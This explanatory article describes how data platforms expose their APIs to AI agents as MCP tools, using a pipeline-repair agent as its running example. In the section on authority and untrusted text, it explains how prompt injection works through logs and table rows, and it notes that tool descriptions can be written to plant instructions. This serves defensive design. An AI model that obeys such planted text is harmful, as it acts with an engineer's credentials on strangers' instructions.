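# Exposing platform APIs to AI agents as tools: methods, permissions and attacks

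## What it means to give an agent a platform's API

Companies that run data platforms increasingly let AI agents inspect and operate those platforms. They offer a language model, as tools, the operations of the programming interface that their engineers' code already uses. Most do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024.

An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations that one program offers to other programs. A billing service might offer operations for listing unpaid invoices and issuing refunds. Many APIs consist of typed methods, which are functions whose arguments and return value have declared types. A method for fetching logs might take a string identifying the job and return a list of log lines. Declared types let software reject a malformed call before it has any effect, and with good documentation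 a newcomer can use the method without reading its code.

That newcomer can be a language model. On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. The available actions are called tools, and each tool is an operation with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the arguments, and the program executes the operation.

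### A pipeline for an agent to repair

A lakehouse is a data platform that keeps tables in cloud object storage and runs queries and pipelines on them. A data pipeline is a chain of transformations that each produce a new table from one or more existing ones. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a small pipeline built on New York taxi data. The first step joins and filters a table of trips and a table of zones to produce table A. The second step cleans A to produce table B, which other systems read.

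They broke this pipeline on purpose, imitating a real incident in which version 2.0 of NumPy, a numerical library for Python, crashed jobs that used version 2.0 of another library, pandas. An agent then had to find and fix the fault. Its tools let it inspect the failed jobs and their logs, query the tables, create data branches (isolated versions of the tables that can later be merged or discarded) and start new runs. In a sample run, the agent read the logs, examined the tables, specified a different software environment in code and ran the pipeline again on a branch. A fixed program, the verifier, decided whether the result could go into production. This repair agent is the running example below.

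Tagliabue and Greco argue that if a platform already has typed and documented methods, opening it to agents is "as trivial as wrapping those methods in MCP routes". The wrapper is a short piece of code that publishes a method under a tool name and passes the arguments through. This is a fair description of the wiring, but the paper also says that Snowflake, a widely used warehouse, and dbt, a tool for building pipelines on it, still don't support this kind of repair when combined, though both have MCP servers. Tagliabue and Greco work for Bauplan Labs, which makes the lakehouse they tested, so they are not neutral judges of other products. They are still right that a tool cannot supply an operation the platform lacks, such as an isolated branch to experiment on.

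### The integration problem and MCP's three roles

Before a common standard existed, each AI application needed its own connector for each service. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, identified this need for custom implementations as the obstacle to connecting new data sources. Ten applications and fifty services could require 500 separate connectors. If they all use one protocol, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of 60 implementations.

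MCP divides that work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user interacts with and that runs the model, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools. It may run on the user's machine or remotely, and the owner of a commercial platform often writes the server for it. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when it connects to a server for local files.

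The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), places most of the responsibility for safety on the host, which enforces security policy, obtains consent and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should be unable to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The lakehouse's server would therefore receive the request for a particular job's logs, but not the discussion that led up to it.

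### One request from question to result

Suppose an engineer types into the host, "Why did last night's taxi pipeline fail?" The client has already sent the lakehouse's server a `tools/list` request, and the server has returned the names, descriptions and schemas of its tools. The server may omit tools that the caller's credentials do not permit. The host combines the lists from all connected servers into one catalogue and gives it to the model with the question. The model has little other information for choosing a tool. Honeycomb, which makes a platform for diagnosing running software, tells its customers that agents choose among its tools based on their names, their descriptions and the user's prompt.

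The model's output names a tool and its arguments. The client turns this into a message in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Without its metadata, the message might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_job_logs",
    "arguments": { "job_id": "taxi-run-2" }
  }
}
```

The metadata adds the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, and requests to protected remote servers also include a credential. Before sending anything, the host can show the call to the engineer and ask for approval. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and it prescribes no particular interface for this.

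The server validates the arguments, checks that the caller may see this job, calls the platform's method and returns the result as text, structured data or both. An unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. If the operation itself fails, for example because a date is out of range, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation the model can use to correct its arguments and try again. Before completing an operation, the server can also return a request for user input, such as confirmation of a deletion. The client then collects the user's answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached.

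Finally, the host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model finds the NumPy crash in the log and either answers the engineer or makes another call. Real investigations take many such rounds. In *What Comes After Observability?* (July 2026), Honeycomb reports that its standard demonstration took an agent eight tool calls a year earlier, and that average calls per session doubled between February and June 2026.

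### History and governance

David Soria Parra proposed the protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic published it on 25 November of that year with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database, among others. Each revision of the specification has a date for a name. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, list five:

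| Version | Main addition or change |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | First public version |
| 2025-03-26 | Remote servers and authorization |
| 2025-06-18 | Structured output; questions from a server to the user |
| 2025-11-25 | Long-running tasks, as an experiment |
| 2026-07-28 | Stateless protocol |

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By 22 October 2026 the foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

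The version of 28 July 2026 removed the protocol's handshake and sessions. According to Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, the earlier design began with a single desktop application talking to a server process on the same machine. Client and server opened with a handshake, and over the web the server then issued a session identifier that every later request had to carry. A company running many copies of a server therefore had to send each client back to the copy that held its session, or else share session data among all the copies. In the new version, every request contains what a server needs to process it, so any copy can answer. The tool's name also travels in a header of the web request, which lets a gateway between client and server route and authorize calls without opening the message body, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

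A repair still needs state to carry over from one call to the next, and that state is now passed explicitly. The tool that creates a data branch returns the branch's name, called a handle, and the model passes it as an argument when it starts a run. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because the model can see the handle and reason about it. But a model can also copy a handle wrongly or supply one that belongs to somebody else. The specification therefore advises servers that authenticate callers to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use the handle, since knowing a branch's name should not be enough to write to it.

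### How much agents use it

MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for building clients and servers, had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million a month a year earlier. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put the total since launch at 5 billion, with more than 4.5 billion of those in the past year. Downloads are a better measure of growth than of the number of users, because automated build systems download the same library repeatedly.

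Counts of actual calls are closer to what matters but harder to find. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, more than doubling in August alone. It gives no absolute number, and a multiple that large may partly reflect a low starting point.

Agents now make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries on the Honeycomb platform, its director of AI strategy, Austin Parker, said in July 2026. By the company's count, agents start about 2 million query runs a month. Queries by humans have not declined. The great majority of the agents' tool calls only run queries, although agents also build dashboards and update reliability targets. Agents working without human direction are the fastest-growing group. Honeycomb's customers are software engineers, who tend to adopt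 such tools early, so agents' share of queries is probably higher there than on a typical business platform.

### Authority and untrusted text

The wrapper that lets an agent use a platform also gives the agent authority over that platform. An agent's permission surface is everything it could read, change or send with its tools and credentials, whether or not the task requires it. For the repair agent, this includes every table its credential can query, even if the fault concerns only taxi trips, and every branch it can write to. If the host also connects the agent to a messaging service, the agent could send those tables to someone outside the company, which it couldn't do with either server alone.

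A large permission surface matters more because an agent can act on instructions that did not come from its user. In prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the text as an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between what it should obey and what it should only take into account. Training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but it does not create that boundary.

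The repair agent cannot avoid this exposure because its job requires reading logs. A log contains whatever the failed job printed, which may include values from the source tables. Anyone who can add a row to those tables may therefore be able to insert text into the model's input. Reading the same log is far less dangerous for a conventional repair script, because its programmer fixed its possible actions in advance and a log line can at most select among them. An agent acts with the engineer's credential but chooses its next action based partly on text that strangers may have written.

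MCP's separation of servers gives limited protection here. One server cannot read what another returns, but both sets of results enter the same conversation, which the model uses to choose its calls to every server. A recent extension, skills, adds more server-supplied text to that conversation. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) introduced skills as a public beta in November. They let a server publish written guidance on how to carry out longer jobs, which the model loads when needed. For the repair agent, a playbook from the lakehouse's own engineers could be very useful. But the model is supposed to follow such guidance, so the host has to know which servers to trust to provide it.

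The protocol cannot settle these matters by itself. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the specification acknowledges this and leaves consent, privacy and tool safety to those who build hosts, clients and servers. The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, goes further, saying that authentication, authorization and input validation remain necessary but that agentic systems bring risks which established defences do not adequately address. The specification relies mainly on a human who can refuse a call, but nobody watches each call made by unattended agents, which are Honeycomb's fastest-growing group. Limits on those agents have to be set through the choice of tools, the credentials and the platform itself.

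## Choosing platform methods and describing them as tools

Suppose the lakehouse in the taxi example has a Python client with seven methods:

```python
list_jobs(status: str | None = None) -> list[Job]
get_job_logs(job_id: str, max_lines: int = 200) -> JobLogs
get_table_schema(table: str, branch: Branch) -> list[Column]
run_query(sql: str, branch: Branch) -> Rows
create_branch(source: Branch) -> Branch
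run_pipeline(pipeline: str, branch: Branch) -> Job
merge_branch(branch: Branch, into: Branch) -> Commit
```

An engineer repairing the pipeline by hand would use these methods in roughly the order listed. `list_jobs` and `get_job_logs` are for observing what has already run, and `get_table_schema` and `run_query` are for exploring the data. The engineer then operates the platform, using `create_branch` to open an isolated branch, `run_pipeline` to write new tables there and `merge_branch` to move the result into production.

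Tagliabue and Greco sort the tools of Bauplan's MCP server in much the same way, into observability, data exploration and execution. These groups reflect what people use a method for, but the method may be able to do more. For example, people mostly use `run_query` to look at tables, but SQL can also delete them.

The claim that typed, documented methods need only a trivial wrapper applies only if the platform already lets a caller inspect past runs and reproduce existing pipelines. The claim is therefore consistent with Tagliabue and Greco's description, in the same paper, of MCP servers as "a necessary but not sufficient condition for automation".

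But wrapping a method as a tool requires further decisions, including how to describe it. A developer who looks up `get_job_logs` usually wants to know how to fetch logs, but a model reads the same text, alongside every other tool's description, to decide whether to fetch them at all.

### Wrapping `get_job_logs`

The method's signature becomes the tool's `inputSchema`, which describes the permitted arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of JSON data. `job_id` becomes a required string. `max_lines` stays optional because it has a default in Python, and the developer can add a limit that the Python type did not express. MCP's SDKs can generate most of this schema from the type declarations.

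The method's documentation becomes the `description`, usually rewritten to cover when to use the tool and where its arguments come from. The return type becomes the `outputSchema`. MCP makes this field optional, but a server that provides one must return results that conform to it, and clients should check that they do. Snowflake's managed MCP server does not return an `outputSchema`, so developers using it have to explain return values in the description.

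The client asks for the definitions with a short message:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list", "params": {} }
```

Without its metadata and the other six tools, the server's response might be:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "get_job_logs",
      "description": "Returns the last lines printed by one pipeline job. Use it to find out why a job failed. Get job_id from list_jobs. Does not start or change any job.",
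      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "job_id": { "type": "string" },
          "max_lines": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 1000 }
        },
        "required": ["job_id"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      },
      "outputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "status": { "enum": ["running", "succeeded", "failed"] },
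          "lines": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
        },
        "required": ["status", "lines"]
      },
      "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The `ttlMs` and `cacheScope` fields are new in the July 2026 version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. Here they let the client reuse the tool list for five minutes and forbid shared intermediaries from storing it, which makes sense if different callers see different tools. Because a client may keep offering a tool for a few minutes after an administrator withdraws it, the server has to check permissions at each call as well as when it compiles the list.

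When the model calls the tool for the failed job, the result contains the log in the declared form:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "{\"status\": \"failed\", \"lines\": [\"ValueError: numpy.dtype size changed\"]}" }],
    "structuredContent": {
      "status": "failed",
      "lines": ["ValueError: numpy.dtype size changed"]
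    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `content` field repeats the structured data as text, which the specification recommends for compatibility with older clients.

Python methods report failures by raising exceptions. The wrapper should catch those the model could act on and return them as results with `isError` set to true. For a `JobNotFound` exception, a useful message would be "No job has the identifier taxi-run-22. Call list_jobs for current identifiers." A raw stack trace would help the model less and might expose the platform's internals. Permission errors need care too, since "You may not read this job" confirms that the job exists. Snowflake's automatically generated tools avoid this by returning "Unknown tool" both when the underlying object does not exist and when the caller's role cannot use it.

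### Wrapping `merge_branch`

`get_job_logs` needs only an identifier from earlier calls, but `merge_branch` depends on a branch that the agent created and wrote to. In ordinary Python, a variable would hold that branch. For example, a short Bauplan script in *Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026) stores the new branch as an object of type `Branch`, passes it to a pipeline run, and merges it into production if the run succeeds. A model can only pass text, so the `create_branch` wrapper returns a handle such as `br_7f3k9q`, which the `merge_branch` wrapper uses to look up the branch.

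Model Context Protocol advises making handles opaque, because people can guess handles that have a visible structure. The description of the tool that creates a handle should state how long the handle lasts, and a call with an expired handle should return an error that says so, so that the model can create another. On a server that does not authenticate its callers, anyone with the handle can use it, so it should be random and short-lived. But an engineer asked to approve a merge on a data platform cannot tell what an opaque handle such as `br_7f3k9q` refers to, so the server can return a readable label with it.

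The wrapper does not need to expose every parameter of the method. `merge_branch` accepts any target, but a repair only ever merges into `main`, the production branch. If the wrapper sets the target itself and leaves `into` out of the tool's parameters, the model cannot choose the wrong target. The description then has to state the consequence of merging, for example: "Merges a branch into main. Other systems read the new tables immediately. Use only after run_pipeline has succeeded on this branch."

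Sent over the web with its metadata, the call looks like this:

```http
POST /lakehouse/mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: lakehouse.example
Mcp-Name: merge_branch
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "merge_branch",
    "arguments": { "branch_id": "br_7f3k9q" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
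      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "repair-host", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The server can hold the merge until a person confirms it, though this doesn't help when the agent is running unattended. The server asks for confirmation by returning a result of type `input_required`, which may include a `requestState` string recording its progress. The client sends that string back with the user's answer, under a new `id`. Supabase, which hosts Postgres databases, plans to use this for queries that would delete data. Its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, told the Model Context Protocol project that such confirmations had been hard to build because Supabase's server keeps no state between requests.

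A lost connection can also cause a method that changes something to run twice. Under the new version, a client whose response stream breaks has to resend the request as a new one. If the server had already carried out the first request, repeating `create_branch` creates a second branch, and repeating `run_pipeline` may run the job twice. The developer can prevent this by having the agent name the branch or run, and having the server return the existing one if that name is already in use.

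### What a schema can check

A schema lets the server reject a call of the wrong form before anything happens. The July 2026 version allows any keyword of the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, so a developer can write fairly strict rules. If `run_pipeline` accepts only branch identifiers that begin with `br_`, for instance, the agent cannot run a pipeline directly on `main`. But many harmful or mistaken calls have exactly the right form:

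| Call | Schema check | Actual problem |
|---|---|---|
| `get_job_logs` with `job` instead of `job_id` | Fails | Wrong argument name |
| `get_job_logs` with the previous night's job | Passes | The agent reads the wrong log |
| `merge_branch` with a branch it never ran | Passes | Untested tables reach production |
| `run_query` with `SELECT count(*) FROM trips` | Passes | None |
| `run_query` with `DELETE FROM trips` | Passes | The agent deletes the data |

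`run_query` is the extreme case because its only important argument is a string, which can hold any SQL statement, so the type declaration is correct but excludes almost nothing. A pattern that bans the word `DELETE` would do little better, since SQL has other ways to destroy data and harmless queries may contain the word.

A careless wrapper can do the same to well-typed methods. OpenAI (2025) published an example agent for supply-chain questions in which one tool calls any of a customer's Databricks functions. The tool takes a function name as a string and a dictionary of parameters of any type. Its schema doesn't list the parameters of functions such as `revenue_risk` and `lookup_product_demand`, so a call with the wrong arguments fails only when it reaches Databricks. The example predates Databricks' current servers.

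Similarly, an output schema can require each log line to be a string, but it cannot ensure that the line is true or free of instructions aimed at the model.

### Behaviour annotations

MCP has a separate place to declare what a tool does to the world. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four annotations, all optional:

| Annotation | Default | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
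| `destructiveHint` | true | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | true | Treat the output as possibly untrusted |

By default, a tool counts as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat. Many servers omit the annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Even an honest developer may find these hints hard to set correctly. `get_job_logs` is clearly read-only, but its `openWorldHint` is less obvious. The lakehouse is a closed system, and the official advice is to set the hint to false for tools with a closed domain. However, the log may contain text that a stranger entered into a source table, which matters to a cautious client, so leaving the hint at its default of true is safer.

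Dishonest or mistaken annotations are the larger problem. When the maintainers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, asked how a client could use an untrusted flag. They settled on calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A developer can still mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Snowflake lets customers annotate tools that run their own stored procedures, but warns that it does not check whether a procedure behaves as declared.

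Annotations help when one company runs both the host and the server. The host could then approve `get_job_logs` automatically and ask the user before running `merge_branch`. As of March 2026, however, most clients trusted a server once it was installed, and none let users filter tools by annotation. The closest widely used feature was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had switched on. If a guarantee matters, Model Context Protocol recommends enforcing it with network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach.

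### Broad tools and narrow ones

A platform can generate tools automatically from everything it offers, publish a short list of tools that someone selected and described, or provide one tool that runs any query. The official servers of Snowflake, Supabase and the lakehouse vendor Databricks mix these approaches.

Snowflake's automatic option covers Cortex Agents, agents that customers build on Snowflake to answer questions about their data. With the setting `selection: "all"`, the server generates a tool for every Cortex Agent that the caller's role may use, up to 50. Nobody has to update the server when a colleague builds a new agent, but an administrator who gives a role access to an agent for some other reason also adds a tool.

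The quality of the generated descriptions depends on the comments people wrote on the agents. Without a comment, the description is just the agent's full name, which Snowflake admits does not tell the client what the agent is for. For overlapping agents, Snowflake advises writing better comments or listing a smaller set by hand. Generating tools from a whole API this way carries the same risk on a larger scale, since the API may include operations that no pipeline repair requires, such as managing users or deleting storage.

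All three companies also offer a general SQL tool, with different limits:

| Platform | General SQL tool | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | `system.ai.dbsql` | The caller's permissions on data and compute; policies on individual calls |
| Snowflake | `SYSTEM_EXECUTE_SQL` | The caller's role; a `read_only` setting; an account-wide setting that forces read-only |
| Supabase | `execute_sql` | A read-only mode; restriction to one project |

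Databricks recommends its SQL tool for development and data engineering, such as checking syntax or writing a pipeline. Microsoft's documentation for Databricks describes the workspace version of the tool's server as "Read and write" and notes that the agent has to poll for the results of long queries. Snowflake's introductory guide sets `read_only` to true for the SQL tool and also includes narrower tools for searching support tickets and analysing financial data.

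Supabase recommends turning on its read-only mode by default. The server then runs `execute_sql` as a Postgres user without write permission, so the database rejects a `DELETE` however the model phrases it. This gives much stronger protection than an annotation or a check on the SQL text. But the mode also disables every other tool that makes changes, including `create_branch` and `merge_branch`. A repair agent in read-only mode could diagnose the NumPy fault but not test a fix, even on an isolated branch.

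Narrow tools avoid free-form SQL. Databricks customers can store a query as a function and publish it, so that the agent supplies only the parameters. Snowflake customers can do the same with functions and stored procedures, and Snowflake's *CREATE MCP SERVER* includes an example definition with a handwritten input schema. Supabase has selected a set of tools that includes both narrow tools and free-form SQL. Anthropic's directory of connectors lists 24 Supabase tools, including `execute_sql`, but most perform one specific operation, such as `pause_project`.

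Databricks and Snowflake steer business users towards another design, a tool that passes a question in ordinary language to an agent on the platform. Databricks says, without giving figures, that its version, Genie One, answers more accurately than an agent writing SQL against raw tables because it uses the customer's definitions of business terms. Such a tool also takes an unrestricted string, but the string's effects depend on which resources the platform's agent can use. The design is better suited to answering a question about quarterly revenue than to resolving a library conflict.

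For pipeline repair, it is probably best to give the agent a narrow tool for each write operation and one general tool for reading. The platform team knows in advance what a repair may change, so it can set separate limits on each write tool. But it can't predict which queries the agent will need to find the fault. The agent might need to count missing values in one table or compare yesterday's rows with today's, and a fixed set of queries would often lack the right one. The database should enforce read-only access for the general tool.

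Narrower tools can still lack oversight, though. In Databricks, calls to `system.ai.dbsql` pass through a gateway that supports policies and records, but calls to the endpoint for individual functions bypass the gateway and do not appear in its tracing tables. Permissions on the underlying functions and data still apply, but a team that chose the narrower tools for safety would have to keep its own record of how the agent used them.

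### How descriptions affect the choice of tool

The first large study of MCP descriptions found many that did not match the tools behind them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 public servers in March 2025, extracted the tools from their source code, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compare each description with the code. They sorted the flaws into 18 types, including these:

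| Flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated tool name | 7,894 |
| Confusing description of what the tool does | 3,572 |
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 |
| No description of the return value | 3,093 |
| No indication of when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Irrelevant detail | 2,904 |
| No mention of side effects | 773 |

The paper reports that 73% of servers have repeated names, but this flaw is less serious than it sounds because MCP only requires names to be unique within a server. If two servers both offer a tool called `search`, the specification's solution is for the host to add a prefix to each name. A wrong parameter meaning or a missing side effect can do damage even with a single server. If the description of `run_pipeline` omits that it overwrites tables, the model has no reason to create a branch first. The paper's sample dates from MCP's first months, and its counts depend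 on a small model's judgement.

The second part of the study tested whether such flaws affect which tools a model chooses. For ten types of server, Wang and colleagues produced descriptions that were good or poor in one respect and kept the code the same. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers and sent 100 requests for each type of server, ranging from "Read file." to detailed accounts of a problem. GPT-4o mini chose the tool 17.8% of the time when the description made its function and proper use clear, and 6.2% when it did not. Accuracy raised the rate from 7.1% to 15.9%, and completeness from 8.4% to 14.3%. Conciseness made little difference, raising it from 9.1% to 10.6%.

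Clearly stating what a tool does mattered most for vague requests, which gave the model little else to go on. Describing the tool completely mattered more as requests became detailed. If an engineer asks only "Why did last night's run fail?", whether the model picks `get_job_logs` therefore depends heavily on whether the tool's description mentions failed jobs.

They then took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time. The comparison figure of 20% is the rate expected from random choice, not the rate at which the model chose that server before the rewrite, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

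The experiments also measured only which server the model chose, not whether better descriptions led to more completed tasks. All five servers could do the job, so choosing a different one would not have been an error. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o mini and may cope better with poor descriptions. The finding that wording alone can shift a model's choice also points to a risk, because whoever writes a description can use it to attract calls or to plant instructions.

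### Written guidance for whole tasks

A tool description covers one operation, but repairing a pipeline takes several in the right order. Bauplan provides agents with skills that give the order of steps for workflows such as ingestion and debugging, alongside its MCP server and documentation formatted for models. Schneider and colleagues, two of whom work for Bauplan, tried to improve these skills automatically and measured the effect.

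They began with a sample of production logs from May 2026, to learn what users and their agents do on the platform:

| Computation | Share | Branch management | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import data into a table | 40% | Merge a branch | 43% |
| Run a query | 35% | Delete a branch | 37% |
| Run a pipeline | 25% | Create a branch | 11% |
| | | Get branch details | 8% |
| | | List branches | 1% |

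The percentages are shares within each column, so they don't show whether merges are more common than queries. They show that work on this platform goes well beyond reading data. Imports and pipeline runs, which both write data, account for 65% of the computation column, so a server limited to read-only SQL would exclude most of the work in that column. But the paper points out that the log is an imperfect guide to which tools an agent needs, because agents use the operations their existing skills describe well. Some rare operations also matter greatly for safety.

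A language model generated 780 tasks from these logs and a list of typical situations and users. Of these, 209 involved creating a new pipeline, 106 importing data and 100 repairing a table, while the rest involved exploring or checking data. Each task came with conditions for success and a list of forbidden actions. Tasks that changed data could also include a script to inspect the result. Automatic checks rejected invalid tasks, and specialists reviewed a sample.

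The agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on an isolated branch for each task. It used Bauplan's command line and Python library rather than MCP tools, so the results apply more to written guidance in general than to tool schemas. The test program then checked the commands the agent had issued, the resulting state of the tables and branches, and the agent's final answer. The score was the fraction of checks passed. One task was to summarize subway journeys in a table on the user's own branch. The test script for this task recomputed the summary from the source table, compared it with the agent's table, and checked that the agent had not created the table on the shared production branch.

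An optimiser called GEPA then revised the skills. It read the scores and error traces, proposed a new version, reran the agent and kept the version that did best on validation tasks. For each of six skills, Schneider and colleagues used 70% of the relevant tasks for rewriting, 15% for choosing the best version and 15% for a final test. On the test tasks, the revised skills scored 12.0% higher than the originals on average, and up to 28.6% higher.

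These are relative gains in checks passed, which is a looser measure than tasks completed. Some checks test whether the agent opened the expected skill, and when those failed, GEPA edited the skill's short description. Part of the improvement may come from agents finding the guidance more often, as in the study of MCP descriptions, rather than from better guidance. The held-out sets were also small. A skill that 100 tasks required would have had only 15 tasks in its final test. The paper calls its evidence preliminary because it tested one model with one coding assistant.

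The revised skills were on average 27 times as long as the originals. They added pointers to documentation, warnings against inventing command options, and general practices such as checking new data on a branch before publishing it. An agent loads a skill only when it needs one, so the extra length uses less context than it would in a tool description, which the model receives with every request. The warning against inventing options is useful when an agent writes commands freely, but a tool with a strict schema would reject an invented argument anyway.

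Gains were smallest on tasks that required several skills at once. GEPA had optimised each skill separately, and Schneider and colleagues propose optimising them together in future work. Many repairs will require several skills, since the agent has to investigate a failure, change a pipeline, check its data and publish the result.

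## Letting the agent write code against the API

When an agent calls tools one at a time, the host runs the model again after every result. To find out why ten jobs failed, the repair agent might call `list_jobs` once and `get_job_logs` ten times. Every log line would then enter its context, which is the text the model reads each time it runs. With code execution, the agent writes a program that calls the tools, a sandbox runs the program, and the model reads only what the program prints. For the ten jobs, the program could be this short:

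```python
from collections import Counter

errors = Counter()
for job in list_jobs(status="failed"):
    log = get_job_logs(job_id=job["id"], max_lines=1000)
    errors.update(line for line in log["lines"] if "Error" in line)

print(errors.most_common(5))
```

The loop, the filter and the count all run without the model, which then reads the five most common error lines.

### The case for code

Tagliabue and Greco think traditional data platforms are hard to automate mostly because their interfaces are varied. Engineers switch between computing clusters, notebooks, SQL editors and warehouses, and an agent would need access to each. They argue that if a platform offers all its operations through code, agents can easily write that code, the cloud can run it immediately and people can safely supervise it.

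Tagliabue and Greco's repair agent also uses smolagents, a framework in which the model writes its actions in Python instead of JSON. They say this makes the model more effective at reasoning about pipelines, but they rely on earlier research for that and did not run the repair with both Python and JSON to compare them.

How well people can supervise the agent's code depends on what the code is for. To repair a pipeline, the agent revises the pipeline file, perhaps to name a different version of pandas, and an engineer can compare it with the old file before the change reaches production. The agent also writes scripts to investigate the fault, like the one above, but the sandbox may run these as soon as the model finishes writing them, so an engineer may only be able to review them afterwards.

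*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is part of the research behind the choice of Python. It named the approach CodeAct and gave two reasons why code might work better than JSON. Models have read far more code than tool calls during training, and a program can combine several tools in one action through variables, loops and conditions.

"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" first tested only how familiar 17 models were with each format, using tasks that required a single call. Most models did about as well with code as with JSON or plain text, or better. The paper then tested the models on 82 harder tasks that typically required several calls to several tools, with at most ten turns for each task. Code produced the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a preview version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks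 with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer turns with code. The open models of the time were too weak to benefit much, and none solved more than 16% in any format.

### How code execution works over MCP

Cloudflare, which runs a network and hosting platform, applied the idea to MCP in September 2025. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, describe how its software fetches a server's tool schemas and turns each into a stub, a typed function declaration without the code that does the work. For `get_job_logs`, the stub might look like this in TypeScript:

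```typescript
/** Returns the last lines printed by one pipeline job.
 *  Get job_id from list_jobs. */
get_job_logs(input: { job_id: string; max_lines?: number }):
  Promise<{
    status: "running" | "succeeded" | "failed";
    lines: string[];
  }>;
```

The model receives these stubs along with a single tool, which runs TypeScript. When the model submits a script, Cloudflare runs it in an isolate, a lightweight sandbox that starts within milliseconds and is built on the JavaScript engine V8. When the script calls `get_job_logs`, the sandbox sends the call to the agent's host program, which adds the access token and forwards the call to the MCP server. The result goes back to the script, and only what the script writes to its console reaches the model.

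The stub's return type comes from the tool's output schema. The schema matters more here than for direct calls, because a model writing a script has to write `log["lines"]` before it has seen any log, while a model that calls `get_job_logs` directly sees the result before deciding what to do with it. In Varda and Pai's example, generated from a documentation server, the return types permit any keys and any values, so the model would have to guess the keys.

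Cloudflare's first version put every stub into the model's context. *Code execution with MCP* (Anthropic, November 2025) proposed letting the agent find stubs when it needs them. Each server becomes a folder and each tool a file, so the agent lists the folders and opens only the relevant files. In Anthropic's example, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. (A token is a word or part of a word. Models read text in tokens, and providers charge by the token.) A search tool can do the same job by returning only names at first and full definitions on request.

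The same design can keep sensitive data from the model. A script might copy customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet into a sales system without printing them. If the script does print them, the client can substitute placeholders and restore the real values when a later call needs them. Agents can also save a script that worked and reuse it as a function.

In 2026 Cloudflare moved the search and the sandbox onto its own MCP server so that any client could use them. Carey explains in a second post, *Code Mode*, that the server covers more than 2,500 API endpoints with two tools. The model passes JavaScript to both. The code for `search` filters the API's machine-readable description, and the code for `execute` makes requests. In Carey's example, a user asks for protection against denial-of-service attacks. The agent narrows the endpoints to ten, inspects one schema, lists the existing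 rules and fetches two configurations in four tool calls.

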